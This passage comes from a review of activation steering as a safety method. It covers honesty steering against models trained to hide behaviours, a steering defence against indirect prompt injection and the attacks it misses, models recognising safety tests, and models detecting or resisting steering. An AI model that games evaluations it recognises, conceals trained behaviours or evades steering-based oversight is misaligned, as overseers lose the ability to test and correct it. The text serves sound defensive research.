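| Games of *Among Us* won by the honest side | 49% | 95% | 80% |

In the second row, a vector computed from the original model still worked after fine-tuning had changed the weights and made the model less honest. This is especially useful because a developer could compute a vector once, from a version they trust, and apply it to later versions.

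The game result is harder to interpret. In *Among Us*, hidden impostors have to lie to the crew, and the researchers steered only the impostors. Impostors who confess will lose, but so will impostors who play badly, and the win rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

The fourth setting, AuditBench, uses models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. An investigating AI agent had to identify the behaviour. With target or mirror steering as a tool, the agent succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time, compared with about 40% with the original benchmark's honesty-steering tool. Steering is used here for evaluation rather than deployment, so some damage to the text is acceptable as long as the confession is recognisable.

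The study covers only two traits, both with clear examples from which to learn a boundary. Herbster and colleagues note that other kinds of misbehaviour may need several directions, and that steering one trait often changes others. They leave refusal, sycophancy and awareness of being tested to future work.

### Steering only what the model reads

Conditional methods use activations to limit which tokens they steer. A simpler approach is to steer only one kind of text. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) does this to protect AI agents against indirect prompt injection, an attack in which an agent obeys instructions in a document or web page as if they came from its user.

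The direction comes from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the agent follows the planted instruction. Russinovich keeps the direction only if it passes causal and capability tests specified in advance. The system then subtracts it from the activations at every tool-output token as the model reads. It doesn't steer the tokens the model generates, which removes one way strong steering produces loops, but the steered tool tokens still influence the output through attention.

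In five models with 8 to 106 billion parameters, the defence cut the success rate of attacks not used to build it from 21–100% to 0–17%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, attackers compromised 0.6% to 7.9% of runs with the defence and 10% to 49% without it. The agents kept 93% to 100% of their usefulness on harmless tasks, though performance fell further on some tasks that required reasoning about the steered text.

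These results are far better than Phi-3 Mini's, even though the steering is always on. Much of the difference may come from the task. Whether a model should refuse depends on what the user wants, which the model has to infer, while an agent should almost never follow instructions from a web page. Steering all web page text in the same direction is therefore rarely wrong.

Attackers who adapted to the benchmark still succeeded about a quarter as often as they did against undefended models. The defence was also weaker against attacks that changed a detail of an action the user had asked for, such as the recipient of a payment, instead of giving a new instruction. It resisted 13 of 18 such attacks. Russinovich found that the steering he tested didn't remove the model's decision to use the attacker's value, and he recommends separate controls that track where such values come from.

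### Steering during training instead

Another option is to steer the model during training but not afterwards. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compares this with ordinary steering in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts about events that happened after its training data ended. Accuracy on these facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but the model also invented answers to other questions more often.

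Ordinary steering returned hallucination to its original level at a coefficient of 2, but accuracy on the new facts dropped to 37% and MMLU accuracy fell substantially. Preventative steering adds the hallucination vector during fine-tuning so that training shifts the weights less toward hallucination. At a coefficient of 1.25, it removed the extra hallucination and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%, with MMLU accuracy almost unchanged.

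The loss of new facts under ordinary steering suggests that sometimes no steering strength is usable because of what the vector represents. A newly learned fact and an invented one are both statements that the original training data didn't support. A vector that suppresses one may also suppress the other. If so, no strength would remove the inventions and keep all the facts, and gentler or better-targeted movement along the same direction wouldn't solve that.

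Preventative steering avoids having to choose a strength for every prompt, but it is much less useful as an emergency measure because the developer has to know which trait to prevent before training and can't adjust the strength of the correction afterwards.

### Making a test seem real

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety check. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026), a post that argues against relying on steering to address the problem, describes how quickly it has grown. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus wrote that one of its tests looked unrealistic. By February 2026, Apollo, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 scored well partly because it recognised it was being tested.

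More recent models show more evaluation awareness. Anthropic examined transcripts of safety tests with tools that read a model's internal state, and had a judge model score each transcript for evaluation awareness. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to mean that awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a critique of the Mythos 5.2 system card, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believes.

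Steering could in principle supply the missing estimate. Testers would run each scenario normally, then while steering against evaluation awareness, and then while steering with a random vector of the same length. They would compare how often the model misbehaves in each run. If misbehaviour rose by 10 points with the awareness vector and by 8 with the random one, most of the increase would come from damage to the model. In the backdoor experiment, the same control showed that the probe direction had no special effect.

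The comparison also needs evidence that steering suppressed the model's awareness of the test, because a model that stops mentioning the test may still recognise it. A vector can have different effects at different strengths, as Hewitt's did, so testers can't assume that stronger steering suppresses awareness more thoroughly and would have to check its effect at the strength they use.

### False facts in Gemma 3

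*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* tests a simpler version of the task, making a model accept something false. The aim was to make Google's Gemma 3 models say "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is, though the correct answer is a falcon. The steering vector was the difference between a model's activations on "owl" and on "hawk" in one short sentence about the caracara. For each steering strength, the paper reports how many answers contained the word "owl" and how well the model solved five simple Python problems.

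The smaller models gave the wrong answer while they could still write code. The larger ones became incoherent before they began to say "owl", so they had no usable range of steering strengths. Two more questions, one about geography and one about planets, produced the same pattern in the three smaller models. The range was narrower in larger models, though the planet question was unexpectedly easy to steer.

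The experiment is very small. Each coding problem is worth 20 percentage points, so the upper limit of the range is approximate. Counting the word "owl" would also count answers that mention owls only to reject them. The vectors came from a single pair of words, but Bas and Novak suggest that even finding a direction takes about ten examples.

Gemma 3 is also an unusual choice because it collapsed far earlier than other families in Liu's tests, so the result may reflect the family more than the model's size. The evidence on size is also mixed. Izawa and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B strongly with no loss of coherence, and Braun and colleagues' larger models held up better than their small ones.

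In the comments on the post, one reader pointed out that these were the simplest possible vectors, and that larger models may have more complex, curved representations, so adding a straight vector would move activations off them sooner. Another recommended steering more layers and using more varied questions. A third suggested that Google might have made its open models harder to steer for safety reasons. The author thought this unlikely because Gemma is meant for research.

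The author accepted that better experiments are needed and offered a different explanation. Larger models may store a fact in more layers and with more redundancy, so one vector at one layer can't override it. A firmly known fact would then be a poor stand-in for evaluation awareness, which is usually a guess from hints in the prompt. The author wrote in the post that a guess may be easier to change, but still worried about the trend with size, since larger models were harder to steer even on the same question.

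### Models that recover from steering

The post argues more broadly that the range of usable steering strengths could close from both ends. Strong steering makes a model incoherent, and weak steering fails if the model detects that its text has gone wrong and corrects it. As models get better at understanding what they have just written, the minimum effective strength should rise.

There is some evidence that models can recover from steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes steering models towards a topic unrelated to the user's question. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes drifted off topic, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on.

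This happened in 3.8% of the larger model's answers and in under 1% of those from smaller Llama and Gemma models. Switching off the 26 sparse-autoencoder features found to contribute to the behaviour reduced recovery by 25%, so most of it depends on something else. Prompts that encouraged the model to monitor itself made recovery four times as common, which would bring it to about 15%.

These rates are low, but they count only recoveries that are explicit in the model's output. If a model resisted the steering without an explicit correction, the result would look the same as if the steering had had no effect. The comparison also includes only one large model, so size may not be the cause.

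Llama 3.3 70B can still be steered despite its visible recovery. Herbster and colleagues used steering to make it more honest over five-turn conversations. Whether the model recovers probably depends on the purpose of the steering. An unrelated topic conflicts openly with the user's question, which gives the model something to notice. Answering honestly about a mistake or refusing a planted instruction fits the conversation. Steering against evaluation awareness is closer to steering toward an unrelated topic if the prompt contains obvious signs of a test, because the model can keep rereading them.

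*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* adds that models can weakly detect steering, and that fine-tuning can strengthen this ability fairly easily. Steering a model during a test could therefore be self-defeating. Few ordinary users can steer a model's activations, so a model that detected steering would have a new reason to think it was being tested.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* points out that a model's resistance to steering could protect it against people who steer it for harmful purposes, but could also interfere with steering meant to make it safer. A developer who trains a model to resist harmful steering might lose the ability to use steering for safety.

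### What defenders of steering reply

Some of these failures come from using a fixed coefficient, which steering does not require. Mirror steering adjusts the intervention for each token, and activation capping intervenes only when a model's activations leave their usual range. Herbster and colleagues found that their adaptive methods worked over a wider range of layers and coefficients than fixed steering, which helps developers when exact calibration is difficult.

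Adapting the steering strength to each prompt works well when the usable range shifts between prompts, but no strength will work on a prompt where the text breaks down before the behaviour appears. The method also depends on detecting when to steer. For honesty in Llama, the boundary put many harmless activations on the wrong side, and for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, there may be no examples from which to learn a boundary.

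Better vectors could help in cases where adapting the steering strength doesn't. Azizi and colleagues' cleaned vectors increased refusals in models where the uncleaned vectors had reduced them. In the comments on the Gemma 3 post, one researcher described a method that steers using directions in the model's weights instead of its activations. The method had worked against evaluation awareness, and tests on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters showed no clear limit as size increased.

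Another reader argued that steering methods could become more sophisticated as models grow. The post's author replied that this would be good news, but safety would still depend on continually finding better methods and on developers making the effort to do so. This worry is fair, especially for evaluation, because a method that has stopped working unnoticed produces the same result as a safe model. In deployment, regular tests with known attacks would at least show that the method had become less effective.

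Steering can also be combined with other safeguards. If steering stops 80% of attacks and a separate filter stops 80%, together they stop 96% if they fail independently. They stop fewer if the same attacks defeat both, so steering is best paired with a safeguard that works differently. One example is Sharma and colleagues' memory filter, which changes what the model reads. Another is Russinovich's proposal to track the origin of each value in an agent's actions, which addresses the attacks that steering handled worst.

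In evaluations, steering combines naturally with more realistic tests. Braun and colleagues needed a much smaller coefficient when the prompt already asked for the sentiment they were steering towards. Similarly, removing a model's suspicion that it is being tested should take less steering when the scenario contains fewer signs of a test. *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3* identified features for evaluation awareness in Gemma 3 27B, steered them to change the model's behaviour, and monitored their activity in scenarios of varying realism. If these readings prove reliable, testers could first use them to find the most convincing version of a scenario, then apply only as much steering as it still needs.
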